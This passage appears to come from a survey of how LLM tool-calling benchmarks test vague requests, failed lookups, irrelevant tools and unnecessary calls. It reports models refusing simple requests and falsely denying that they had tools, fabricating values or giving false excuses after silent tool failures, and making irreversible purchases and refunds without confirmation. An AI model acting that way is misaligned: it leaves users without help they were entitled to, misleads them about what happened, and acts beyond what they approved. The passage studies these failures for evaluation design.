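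Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each complication by the share of turns a model got right before its first mistake. GPT-4o's share barely changed when the user changed a value before the tool had run (67.9% without the change and 68.7% with it), but it fell from 68.5% to 56.5% when the user changed a value afterwards. The researchers think this happens because the model treats the task as finished once a call has run. This would matter in the Dana case if the user wrote "Actually, make it 14:00" after the move, because the assistant would need to call `update_event` again with the new time and the old identifier. GPT-4o's share also fell, from 74.4% to 66.3%, when answers pointed to information elsewhere.

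### Details from much earlier in the conversation

A user may also rely on something they said much earlier in the conversation. *ToolHaystack* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with conversations of about 32 turns, in which the details needed for the final request are spread among unrelated tasks. In one example, a user books a restaurant for their birthday on 15 May, later cancels the booking to go to Hawaii, and then says that John's birthday is four days after theirs. To check whether John's present will arrive in time, the assistant has to work out that the deadline is 19 May.

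The test has three kinds of cases, each with an easier and a harder version. The model has to recall an earlier detail, use the latest version of a detail that changed, or notice that the user never gave a necessary detail. GPT-4o scored 83.3% on short conversations that needed the same tools, but averaged 35.9% on the long ones. The best model, GPT-4.5 Preview, averaged 42.1%, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 32% as the number of unrelated tasks rose from one to twenty.

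Commercial models were right 94% of the time when the detail came from the task just before the request. When it came from further back, their accuracy varied between 42% and 75% with no steady decline, so distance alone doesn't explain the drop.

Scores were lowest when the detail was missing altogether. In one case, the user asks for a list of web domains and refers to "the page number we talked about last time", but the conversation contains no page number. The reference answer marks it as "MISSING". GPT-4o-mini filled in 3, apparently at random, and DeepSeek-V3 filled in 1, the tool's default. A default is reasonable if the user has no preference, but this user clearly had a particular page in mind.

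Four models scored 0% on these cases. They may have invented a value every time, or they may have had trouble using the scorer's required format to report a missing value. A test that let them ask a question would help show which.

### Simulated users

A fixed conversation has no reply to a question its author didn't expect, so many tests use a simulated user, like the shop customer in *τ-bench*. The simulated user has to hold back some details until the assistant asks for them. In the case with two Danas, its instructions might include a surname, which it should give only if the assistant asks which Dana to tell.

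The rules for the simulated user affect what the test measures. Pu and colleagues let their simulated user answer only questions about the deleted details. It responded to any other question by telling the assistant to use its own judgment, so the assistant couldn't get help with the rest of the task.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, November 2026) used a simulated user at a much larger scale. It has 2,620 underspecified problems and covers 1,827 tools with 11,004 endpoints, the separate operations those tools offer. Each problem gives the model an average of 26.5 endpoints. GPT-4o-mini wrote the opening requests and, for each one, two to four details for the simulated user to withhold.

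In one problem, the user says, "I heard there's a big game coming up soon", and wants to know when it is. The user at first leaves out the league (NBA), city (Los Angeles), team (Lakers) and month (October). Google's Gemma 4 asked which sport the user meant, received the details, and found a date. GPT-4o-mini never asked and gave the date of an unrelated playoff game.

After the first answer, the simulated user makes two follow-up requests, which build on the conversation so far. It sees only the messages between user and assistant, not the tool calls or their results. A language model then judges whether each request succeeded. All nine tested models scored lower on both follow-ups than on the first request. These are the results for five of them, in percent:

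| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 24.9 |

The test can't establish that models are bad at carrying information forward, because the judge saw only the tool results for the current request and could mistake a value that the model had correctly reused for an invented one. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the drop this explains. GPT-OSS-120B's score also declined because, in 56.1% of its conversations, it gave an answer without calling the tool that ends a request. The simulated user then kept talking, and the judge sometimes scored a later, unrelated answer.

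### When the simulated user makes mistakes

A simulated user can make a task easier, harder or impossible. In GPT-4o-mini's conversation about the Lakers, the assistant eventually gave up. The simulated user then said it had found the date on its own, 28 October against the Sacramento Kings. Neither the conversation nor the simulated user's instructions had mentioned this game, but the rest of the conversation was about it.

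*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured the effect by testing one assistant, GPT-5.5, on the same 375 customer-service tasks with seven different simulated users. Its average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulated user. Each task ran only once per simulated user, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance alone. Leaderboard positions often depend on much smaller differences, so scores from tests with different simulated users aren't comparable.

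The simulated user broke its instructions in 24.4% of the runs that the assistant passed, most often by giving information too early. One simulated customer gave a name and phone number before the assistant had asked for either. This kind of mistake barely changed the pass rate, but in successful runs the assistant made about one fewer tool call on average. Similarly, in the case with two Danas, a user who started with "tell Dana Okafor" would let the assistant pass without having to notice that there was a choice.

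Less common faults can matter more. When the simulated user abandoned its goal or accepted the wrong outcome, the assistant's pass rate fell by about 52 points.

Reported error rates for simulated users vary widely. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) checked 312 replies by hand and found four wrong, or 1.3%. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of *τ-bench*, a model judge found at least one user error in 62.8% of the runs with one assistant, and an error that affected the result in 23.9%. *AppWorld-UL* counts wrong replies, while *J-tau* counts conversations that contain an error. If 1.3% of replies are wrong and a conversation has ten replies, about 12% of conversations will contain an error. That is still far below 62.8%, so the simulated users or the checkers' standards probably differ too.

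Even a simulated user that follows its instructions may not behave like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the user's role in 165 *τ-bench* tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and showed less uncertainty, so the assistant succeeded more often than it did with people. Assistants are therefore likely to have more trouble with vague requests from real users than these tests suggest.

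Gholami and colleagues tried to improve their simulated user with a checker and a fixer. Before a message reaches the assistant, the checker compares it with the conversation and looks for eleven faults, such as repetition, made-up facts, ignoring the assistant's question, or reusing the same sentence pattern. If it finds any, the fixer rewrites the message. The same language model simulates the user, checks the messages and rewrites them.

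They tested this on 1,272 messages, and the fixer rewrote 536 of them. Under a separate set of fixed rules, the originals had 335 defects and the new versions had 197, a drop of 41.2%. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, human judges preferred the new version 63.3% of the time. They preferred it about three times in four when the original had ignored the conversation or failed to move the task forward. When the only fault was a repeated sentence pattern, their preference was no clearer than chance. They usually preferred the original when the checker had flagged it as too long.

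The pipeline mostly improves wording. The checker missed the invented game against the Kings because its rules forbid the simulated user from attributing false facts to the assistant, but not from making up its own. A test author could add a rule that the simulated user may only state facts about the task that appear in its instructions or the conversation.

### When the value never arrives

Sometimes the assistant makes the right lookup but the tool returns nothing usable. The assistant then has to say so rather than make up the missing information. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this in September 2026 with 1,024 requests for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance. The harness forced the model to call the tool and returned an unusable result every time, including on retries.

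A model judge sorted the answers into four groups. In an honest report, the assistant says that the lookup failed. In a false excuse, it gives another reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", even though the tool's schema includes balance lookups. In a hedged answer, it gives a value with a warning. In a fabrication, it gives a value without a warning, for example by repeating a garbled result as if it were the balance. Sethi and colleagues count false excuses and fabrications as dishonest.

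They based their main results on the 688 requests that the tool's schema clearly covered. With a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest 14.1% of the time, almost always through fabrication. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool admitted that it had failed:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Status "ok", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
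| Status "ok", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", without the field the model needed | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "error", for a server error or a timeout | 0.0% |

Tests of how an assistant handles failed lookups should therefore include silent failures as well as error messages. An assistant that passes every timeout case might still tell the user it has messaged Dana after `search_contacts` returned "ok" but no contact.

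A short addition to the prompt reduced the dishonesty rate to 0.87%. The model had to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and the prompt listed the kinds of result that count as failures. Compared with the original prompt, 92 answers improved and one got worse. But every lookup in the test failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have looked perfectly honest. A fairer test would include lookups that work, to check that the model still uses the values they return.

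The evidence comes mostly from one model, and people checked only 30 of the judge's labels. Three other models also fabricated more when the prompt told them to rely on the tool's result. The study scored only what the model told the user, and each request had only one tool available. When one tool call depends on another's result, a model could also pass a made-up identifier to the next tool, and the call would run without an error if that identifier happened to exist.

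## When no available tool fits the request

Sometimes none of an assistant's tools can do what the user asks. For example, a user might ask an assistant to move a call to Thursday when none of its five tools can reschedule calls. Tests usually cover such requests with no-call cases, in which any tool call counts as a failure.

### BFCL's irrelevance cases

Patil and colleagues included irrelevance cases in BFCL to test whether models can abstain from calling a tool when none fits. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reproduces one of them. The user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only tool calculates body mass index from a person's weight and height. To call this tool, a model would have to treat the triangle's height as a person's and make up a weight.

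Even strong models make such calls fairly often. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, which also covers calls that fit the request but aren't needed. On BFCL's irrelevance cases, leading models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right 80.2% of the time on average, while open-source models averaged 62.5%. These open-source models have only 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the gap may have more to do with size than with openness. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, scored 78.89% on the April leaderboard.

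Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) make two criticisms of these cases in *When2Call*. One is that the tools are often so unrelated to the request that a model can easily rule them out. This isn't true of every case. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a small model that, after extra training, called tools that only resembled what the user needed. It called a tool for the internal rate of return when a user asked for the external one, and a mortgage calculator when a user asked about compound interest.

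The other criticism is that the scorer checks only whether the model made a call, not what it did instead. In the triangle case, a model would pass whether it gave the correct area (25 square metres), said it couldn't calculate areas, or confidently gave a wrong number.

A model can even pass an irrelevance test because it writes calls badly. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 100% on irrelevance and 0% on every BFCL category that needs a call, because BFCL's parser couldn't find a call in any of its answers. Most of the answers were prose, often with the call written out as Python code. With a more lenient parser, its irrelevance score fell to 87.5%.

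### Four possible behaviours

Ross and colleagues published When2Call in April 2025 to address both problems. It has 3,652 questions and distinguishes four behaviours: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for more information, and saying that the available tools can't answer the question. Every question needs a tool, for example to get live information or search a database, so a direct answer is always wrong.

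The questions come from BFCL's live cases. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, first removed those that a model could answer from general knowledge or with a calculator. Each remaining question then led to up to three test questions. The examples here use the five-tool assistant:

- **Call a tool.** The original question stays as it is: "Add a dentist appointment on Friday at 9:30."
- **Ask for more information.** A program picks one required argument and Mixtral rewrites the question without it: "Add a dentist appointment on Friday." Ross and colleagues did this only for tools with at least two required arguments, since otherwise the question would have almost no content left.
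- **Say that it can't answer.** Mixtral reads the tool's schema and writes a related question that the tool can't answer, such as "Which dentists near me are free on Friday at 9:30?"

Ross and colleagues produced 1,295 questions that need a tool call, 1,062 that require asking the user for a missing argument, and 1,295 that the tools can't answer. The last kind was the hardest to write. They manually checked 50 of these and found nine with faults, such as a vague request or one that a model could partly answer without a tool. They also checked 50 of the questions with a missing argument and found no faults.

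Each question also comes with a sample answer for each behaviour. The tool calls came from BFCL, and Mixtral wrote the other three answers. The main scoring method uses log-probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to write a given text, and counts the most likely of the four sample answers as the model's choice. The method is fast and gives the same result every time, and the order of the options can't influence the model because the prompt doesn't list them.

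Developers of closed models usually don't release these probabilities, so Ross and colleagues had those models write their own answers and used GPT-4-Turbo to classify each answer as one of the four behaviours. To save money, they did this for only 300 questions.

### What the models did instead of calling

The models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The main measure is macro F1. For each behaviour, precision (*P*) is how often the model was right when it chose that behaviour, and recall (*R*) is how often it chose the behaviour when it should have. F1 combines the two as *2PR / (P + R)*. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all behaviours, so a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one.

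Ross and colleagues report a macro F1 of 37.8 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the open models they hadn't trained themselves. But this number seems to be the model's accuracy. Calculated from the study's counts of the model's answers, its macro F1 is only 17.6, close to the 16.6 reported for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The scoring method also lowers every model's macro F1. A direct answer is never correct, so its F1 is always 0, and even a nearly perfect model could score only about 75.

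Llama 3.1 70B also tended to invent tools. For 258 of the questions, the prompt offered no tools, but the model still preferred to write a tool call 57% of the time.

The models differed most on the questions that their tools couldn't answer. These percentages come from the study's counts:

| Model | Answered directly | Called a tool | Asked the user | Said it couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
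| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.7% | 79.5% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.5% | 36.9% | 46.3% | 4.3% |
| xLAM 7B | 19.2% | 24.2% | 43.9% | 12.7% |

A scorer that only checked whether the model called a tool would pass xLAM 7B on about 76% of these questions, but the model gave the right kind of response on just 12.7%. It usually asked the user for more information, which wouldn't help because no tool could use the answer. GPT-4o scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance cases but 61.3% on When2Call.

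Ross and colleagues think scoring by log-probabilities can underrate models trained on similar answers, since one of their own models scored 52.4 that way and 66.1 with the judge. But the two scores may not be comparable, because the log-probability score includes the behaviour whose F1 is always 0. The judge's scores apparently don't, since GPT-4-Turbo could not otherwise have an F1 of 64.6 with an accuracy of 64.3%. Without that behaviour, Ross and colleagues' model would score 69.9 by log-probabilities, so that method may not underrate it.

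### The cost of training for restraint

Ross and colleagues also trained two small NVIDIA models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on examples made in the same way as the test. They first did this by supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers. They then tried preference training, in which the model sees a correct answer next to a wrong one and learns to prefer the correct one. These are the models' scores on BFCL's live calls and its irrelevance cases, in percent:

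| Training | 4B: calls | 4B: irrelevance | 8B: calls | 8B: irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-calling examples | 57.9 | 41.1 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| Supervised training with When2Call examples added | 51.7 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary examples, then preference training | 54.0 | 77.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

Supervised training made both models better at not calling a tool when none fits, but worse at calling tools. The 4B model's score on calls fell by 6.2 points. Preference training worked better, probably in part because half of its examples contrasted a correct call with a faulty one. The 8B model's score on calls rose slightly with it.

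But preference training also made the 8B model less likely to call a tool when one was needed, which the BFCL score doesn't show. On When2Call's own questions that needed a call, the model chose to call 97.4% of the time before preference training and 76.6% afterwards. In about half of the new mistakes, it said that it couldn't answer.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* traces a more extreme case to the training data. The model whose accuracy on BFCL's non-live cases fell by 57 points had been trained on public examples that included many refusals, in which an assistant says it has no suitable tool. After training, the model made no call on 374 of 400 simple requests that needed one. In 255 answers, it denied having access to the tool that the prompt had described.

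Removing the refusals from the training data restored most of the model's ability to call tools, but its irrelevance score was then 75.0%, down from 88.8% before any extra training. Adding examples in which the necessary tool was missing didn't raise the score. Adding near misses, in which the model sees a tool on the right topic that can't do what the user wants, raised it to 89.6%.

Near misses had their own drawback. In an online shop whose tools the model hadn't seen in training, it made 64 purchases, refunds and other irreversible calls without first asking the user to confirm, up from 24 without the near misses. A developer who trains a model to make fewer wrong calls should also test whether it still makes the right ones and still asks for confirmation before irreversible ones.

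### When the arguments fit but the tool doesn't

Near misses may be hard because models give too much weight to whether they can fill in a tool's arguments. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names this structural alignment bias, the tendency to call a tool when the details in a request match its arguments one to one, even though the tool can't do what the user wants.

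Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Record in my timesheet that I started the tax report on Friday at 9:30." The assistant has no timesheet tool, but the request supplies a title, a date and a start time, which are the three required arguments of `create_event`. A model with this bias might add the tax report to the calendar.

To measure the bias, Liu and colleagues made 101 templates from tools in existing tests. Each template leaves a gap for the kind of thing the tool deals with. Filling the gap in different ways creates tools with identical arguments but different purposes, such as one that recommends sandals and another that recommends hiking shoes. They then paired requests meant for one tool with another tool from the same template, producing 5,050 cases in which any call is a mistake.

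Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters called the wrong tool in 10.5% to 41.9% of these cases. When Liu and colleagues paired requests with tools at random, the rate was never above 0.16%. The rate rose again when they gave the tools more arguments and added matching details to the requests. When the tools had four extra arguments, Qwen3-14B called the wrong tool 90.4% of the time.

The random pairs also help explain why BFCL's irrelevance cases are harder than they look. One version of Qwen3-4B made a call in 11% of BFCL's 240 non-live irrelevance cases, while another version made one in only 0.16% of the random pairs. So BFCL must include a fair number of cases where the tools more closely match the request.

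Liu and colleagues then changed the tools to test whether the matching arguments were the cause. They replaced one argument with another that the request didn't mention, so the match was no longer complete. The tool was just as useless as before, but Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 53.4% to 23.2%.

The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the models respond to words shared by the request and the tool's text. When they moved some of the user's details from the arguments into the tool's description, the tool's text became more similar to the request, but the models called the tool less often.

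The bias also affects larger models. Qwen3-32B had a higher error rate than the 4B, 8B and 14B versions. Letting Qwen3-14B reason before it answered lowered its error rate from 50.8% to 29.2% on a small sample. The study didn't test any leading commercial models or multi-turn conversations.

### Ways to reduce the bias

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention links, which carry information from one part of the text to another. They estimated how much each link contributed to a call or a refusal, and compared the results with those for altered versions of the same cases. Some links mainly helped the model check whether the tool suited the user's goal, while others mainly helped it match details to the tool's arguments. When a model made a wrong call, the checking links were weaker and the matching links were stronger.

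Their remedy strengthens the most important checking links by 10% to 50% and weakens the most important matching links by a similar amount. In Qwen3-8B, each group contains only 23 links. The table compares this with other remedies for the same model, on cases whose tools have one extra argument:

| Remedy | Wrong calls |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
| An instruction to point out when no tool can be used | 34.3% |
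| A complete example of a correct refusal in the prompt | 84.1% |
| Adjusted attention links | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuning on similar cases | 2.5% |

The example made the problem much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing another complete tool definition strengthened the bias. Fine-tuning had the lowest error rate, but When2Call's results suggest it could also make a model too reluctant to call tools.

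Adjusting the links seems to do less damage. On ACEBench, a separate test of ordinary tool calls, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 67% on single calls and rose from 62% to 66% on parallel calls. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and a developer who uses a commercial model through an API can only change the prompt, the tools or the harness.

Test authors can use the same finding to write harder no-call cases. They can write a request that supplies a value for every argument of the available tool but is for a different task, instead of offering a random tool. The timesheet request is one example.

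### Balancing call and no-call cases

A test also needs a sensible mix of cases. Suppose that a suite has 80 cases that need a call and 20 that need none, and that the scorer checks only whether the assistant made a call. The table shows three assistants:

| Assistant | Call cases passed | No-call cases passed | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.44 |
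| Never calls | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Usually decides correctly | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.86 |

The assistant that always calls a tool is 80% accurate, even though it never decides whether a call is needed. Its precision on calls is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for calling is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8, or 0.89. Its F1 for not calling is 0, so its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. Macro F1 therefore separates this assistant from the good one much more clearly than accuracy does.

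Macro F1 still depends on the mix of cases. With 50 cases of each kind, the assistant that always calls would score 0.33, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Reporting the pass rates for the two kinds of case separately is clearer. For this assistant they are 100% and 0%, whatever the mix.

An assistant that never calls a tool gets full marks on a suite with only no-call cases. BFCL avoids this by also including cases that require a call. According to EvalScope, version 4 has 1,124 irrelevance cases out of 5,106. A model that never calls a tool would still get 10 of the 100 points, because irrelevance makes up 10% of the total score. In a simple average of four BFCL categories, Phi-4-mini got 25% without producing any readable calls.

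Test designers can also pair each case that needs no tool call with a very similar one that does, and give credit only if the assistant passes both. For example, if the calendar tool can change an event's time but not its date, the assistant should use it for "Move my call with Dana to 13:30" but not for "Move my call with Dana to Thursday." An assistant that always changes the calendar, or never does, would fail one of the two requests and get no credit.

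### When the tools can do only part of the job

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) makes solvable tasks unsolvable by removing an essential tool or rewriting the request to depend on private information the model can't access.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, automated the choice of tools to remove. They had three strong models attempt each task and treated a tool as critical if every successful run used it. Removing all the critical tools produced 1,036 tasks. People checked 283 of them and found that over 94% of those were impossible.

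Each model was instructed to judge whether the task was possible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on in 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. The tasks from *τ-bench* were especially difficult, perhaps because they need long chains of calls, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly carried on in 99.1% of them. The error rate has the same weakness as a suite of no-call cases, since a model that always stopped would score a perfect 0%.

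Removing every critical tool also makes the task more obviously impossible than it needs to be. Moving the call with Dana and telling her requires four of the assistant's five tools, so removing those would leave only `create_event`. A more realistic problem is a partial fit, where the tools can do only part of what the user wants.

Suppose that the assistant has lost only `send_message`. It can still move the call, but it can't tell Dana. These are some possible responses:

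| Response | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Moves the call, says that it can't message Dana and suggests wording for the user to send | Pass |
| Says that it can move the call but not tell Dana, and asks whether to go ahead | Pass |
| Says that it can't help | Fail, because it could have moved the call |
| Moves the call and says "Done" | Fail, because the user will assume that Dana knows |
| Moves the call and adds an event called "Tell Dana" | Fail if it doesn't mention that Dana hasn't heard, and debatable otherwise |

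None of the scoring methods above handles this well. An irrelevance scorer would fail the first response because it includes a call, but would pass an assistant that simply said it couldn't help. When2Call allows only one behaviour per question, while the first response combines a call with an admission that the assistant can't do the rest. The stop signal used by Cheng and colleagues gives no credit for doing the half of the request that was possible.

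A better scorer for this case would accept the calendar whether or not the assistant moved the call, but it would also have to check the reply. If the assistant moved the call, it must tell the user that Dana doesn't know yet. Otherwise, it must offer to move the call.

The right response also depends on which tool is missing. If the assistant had `send_message` but not `update_event`, it could tell Dana about a new time but couldn't move the call. Sending the message would be a mistake, because the user's calendar would still show the call at 10:00. An assistant should do part of a request only if that part is useful by itself and does no harm without the rest. Even moving the call without telling Dana carries some risk, because a user who overlooks the warning will expect her at 13:00 while she expects to talk at 10:00.

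## When a tool fits but is not needed

When a tool fits a request, the model may still be able to answer without it. Whether it needs the call depends on what it can do unaided, so the right behaviour can vary between models, whereas it is the same for every model when no tool fits.

Suppose the assistant has just moved the call with Dana, and the user asks, "When does my budget review start?" The assistant read the calendar a minute ago and can answer "15:00" from the conversation. Another call to `list_events` would fit the request and return the same start time, but it would add cost and delay.

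### Why one label can't suit every model

Some requests, such as checking a user's calendar, need a tool whatever the model. For arithmetic and general knowledge, whether a tool is needed can depend on the model. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a test of these cases. It has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools and with easy, medium and hard tasks. The tasks require a model to calculate something, recall a fact or follow a procedure such as a short program. One easy task is to name the capital of France, while a hard one is to answer a question about an invented organisation that only the tool's documents describe.

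The researchers checked the difficulty levels by running 2,700 tasks without any tools. These are the results for four of the six models, in percent correct:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 | 48.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 63.7 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 69.1 | 21.3 |

If a test author labelled every easy task "no tool needed", the label would be wrong on 63% of them for Qwen3-1.7B and 17% for Qwen3-32B. A scorer that penalised calls on easy tasks would reward the smaller model for guessing. The labels would also go out of date as models improve.

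In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled tool use as needed or not needed separately for each model, based on that model's own performance. Even by this fairer standard, the four models they tested made the wrong decision about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

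A single attempt without tools is a noisy measure of whether a model needs them, because the model may get lucky. Zeng and colleagues had models attempt each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools and measured need by the share of correct answers. When given a Python interpreter, Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls even on problems it nearly always solved alone.

### Need, utility and affordability

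Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, run each test item in three ways: without the tool, with the tool forced, and with the model free to choose. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. If *s_NT* is the score with no tool and *s_AT* is the score with the tool forced, they define three things:

- **Need:** the model needs the tool if *s_NT* is below a threshold for acceptable quality.
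- **Utility:** the gain from the tool is *Δ = s_AT − s_NT*, which can be negative.
- **Affordability:** the gain has to justify the cost of the call. If a budget allows only *K* calls, the best plan spends them on the *K* items with the largest positive gains.

How much a model needs a tool limits how useful the tool can be. A model that scores 0.9 out of 1 unaided can gain at most 0.1 from any tool. But a low unaided score doesn't guarantee that a tool will help, because a search may find nothing useful or the model may use the tool badly. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, solved 18% of a set of word problems with large numbers by itself, but only 2% when it had to use a calculator.

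### What search added

The main task uses 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. The model writes a paragraph about each one, with or without web search. GPT-4o then splits the paragraph into separate claims and checks them online, and the score is the share of claims that are correct. The percentages in this table show how often the model searched:

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
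|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the items and ended up with the same average as when it never searched. Mistral never searched when it had the choice, even though searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13.

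These averages combine gains and losses. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B scored at least 0.9 on 150 items. When it had to search, its score fell below 0.9 on 48 of these (32%) and rose to a higher band on 154 of the other 350 (44%).

One of the losses was on "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and got a perfect score. With search, it got pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey. The model wrote about the two teams instead and scored 0.58, so the utility of the search was −0.42.

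The 32% probably overstates the harm. Wu and colleagues selected those 150 items because they scored well in one run, and some would probably score lower in a second run even without search, since GPT-4o's fact-checking can vary. Even a drop from 0.90 to 0.89 also counts. Repeating the run without search would show how many of these drops happen anyway. When a judge rated the same model's answers for completeness and relevance instead, only 11.4% of the top-rated answers got worse with search on completeness and 8.5% on relevance.

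The hindsight column has a similar problem, because it takes the better of two noisy runs for each item. Suppose search has no effect, and each run scores either 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability. The average is 0.9 with or without search, but the better of the two runs averages 0.95. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent room for improvement, from 0.86 to 0.94, may therefore be luck.

Wu and colleagues describe the hindsight score as an upper bound, since no real assistant can see both outcomes before it decides. A fairer estimate would use several runs with search and several without. A tester could use half of each set to decide whether to search for each item, and the other half to score that decision.

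Outdated reference answers can also make searching look harmful. On 314 short factual questions adapted from BFCL, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.65 without search to 0.57 when it had to search, while all six open models improved by at least 0.25. One question is who runs Berkshire Hathaway, and the reference answer is Warren Buffett, who stepped down as chief executive at the end of 2025. A model that searched in 2026 and gave the current name would be marked wrong. It isn't clear how much of GPT-5.5's drop comes from outdated answers.

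### Choosing with and without a budget

Models also make unnecessary calls to tools that are free and always right. On a set of multiplication problems, GPT-5.5 was correct 99% of the time without a calculator, but it used one for 66% of the problems. These calls did not harm its answers, so a test that scored only the answers would not reveal them.

Asking a model whether it needs help isn't a reliable way to find out. The answers changed with the wording of the question, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering that it needed no help.

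Wu and colleagues then gave the models an imaginary budget of $10,000 and a price per search. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they often overspent, even when the prompt stated how many searches they had left. They were also poor at saving their searches for the items that would benefit most. A harness can enforce the limit by refusing further calls, but the budget would then go to whichever requests came first.

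A small classifier that predicts whether the model needs a tool did better in some cases. It uses the model's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a request. For GPT-OSS-120B, the classifier raised the score on the 500 names and terms from 0.72 to 0.76. Always searching also scored 0.76, but the classifier searched on only 72% of the items. This was still more searching than the model had done on its own, because the model had been searching too little.

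The same method lowered Mistral's score on the word problems from 0.51 to 0.43 because it sent more of them to the calculator, which Mistral used badly. Classifiers that predicted utility directly were less reliable, since utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

### Reading need from hidden states

Sun and colleagues found stronger evidence that a model's hidden states contain information about whether a tool is needed. They first tried simpler remedies, because the models called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

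Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. For a version of Qwen3-4B, each call avoided on a hard task lowered accuracy about 2.5 times as much as one avoided on an easy task. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some of them, but Llama 3.3 70B described calls instead of making them, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

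The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on 900 tasks to predict from the hidden states whether the model would fail without a tool. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Their method, Probe&Prefill, uses this prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply, which states either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. The model continues from there. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The change in accuracy varied widely between models, from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a gain of 5.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

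The probe may partly detect how hard a task looks. Hard tasks in When2Tool often contain huge numbers or invented names, which a classifier could recognise without any information about the model's abilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 among tasks of the same difficulty level. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled out such cues.

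The signal also seems weaker for less artificial requests. Without retraining, the probe had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80 on six existing sets of factual questions. Wu and colleagues' need classifiers ranged from 0.50 to 0.88 on three web search tasks, although they used only each model's last layer and might have done better with more layers. The title's claim that models "already know" when to call tools therefore fits When2Tool's artificial tasks better than ordinary questions.

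### When an unused tool changes the answer

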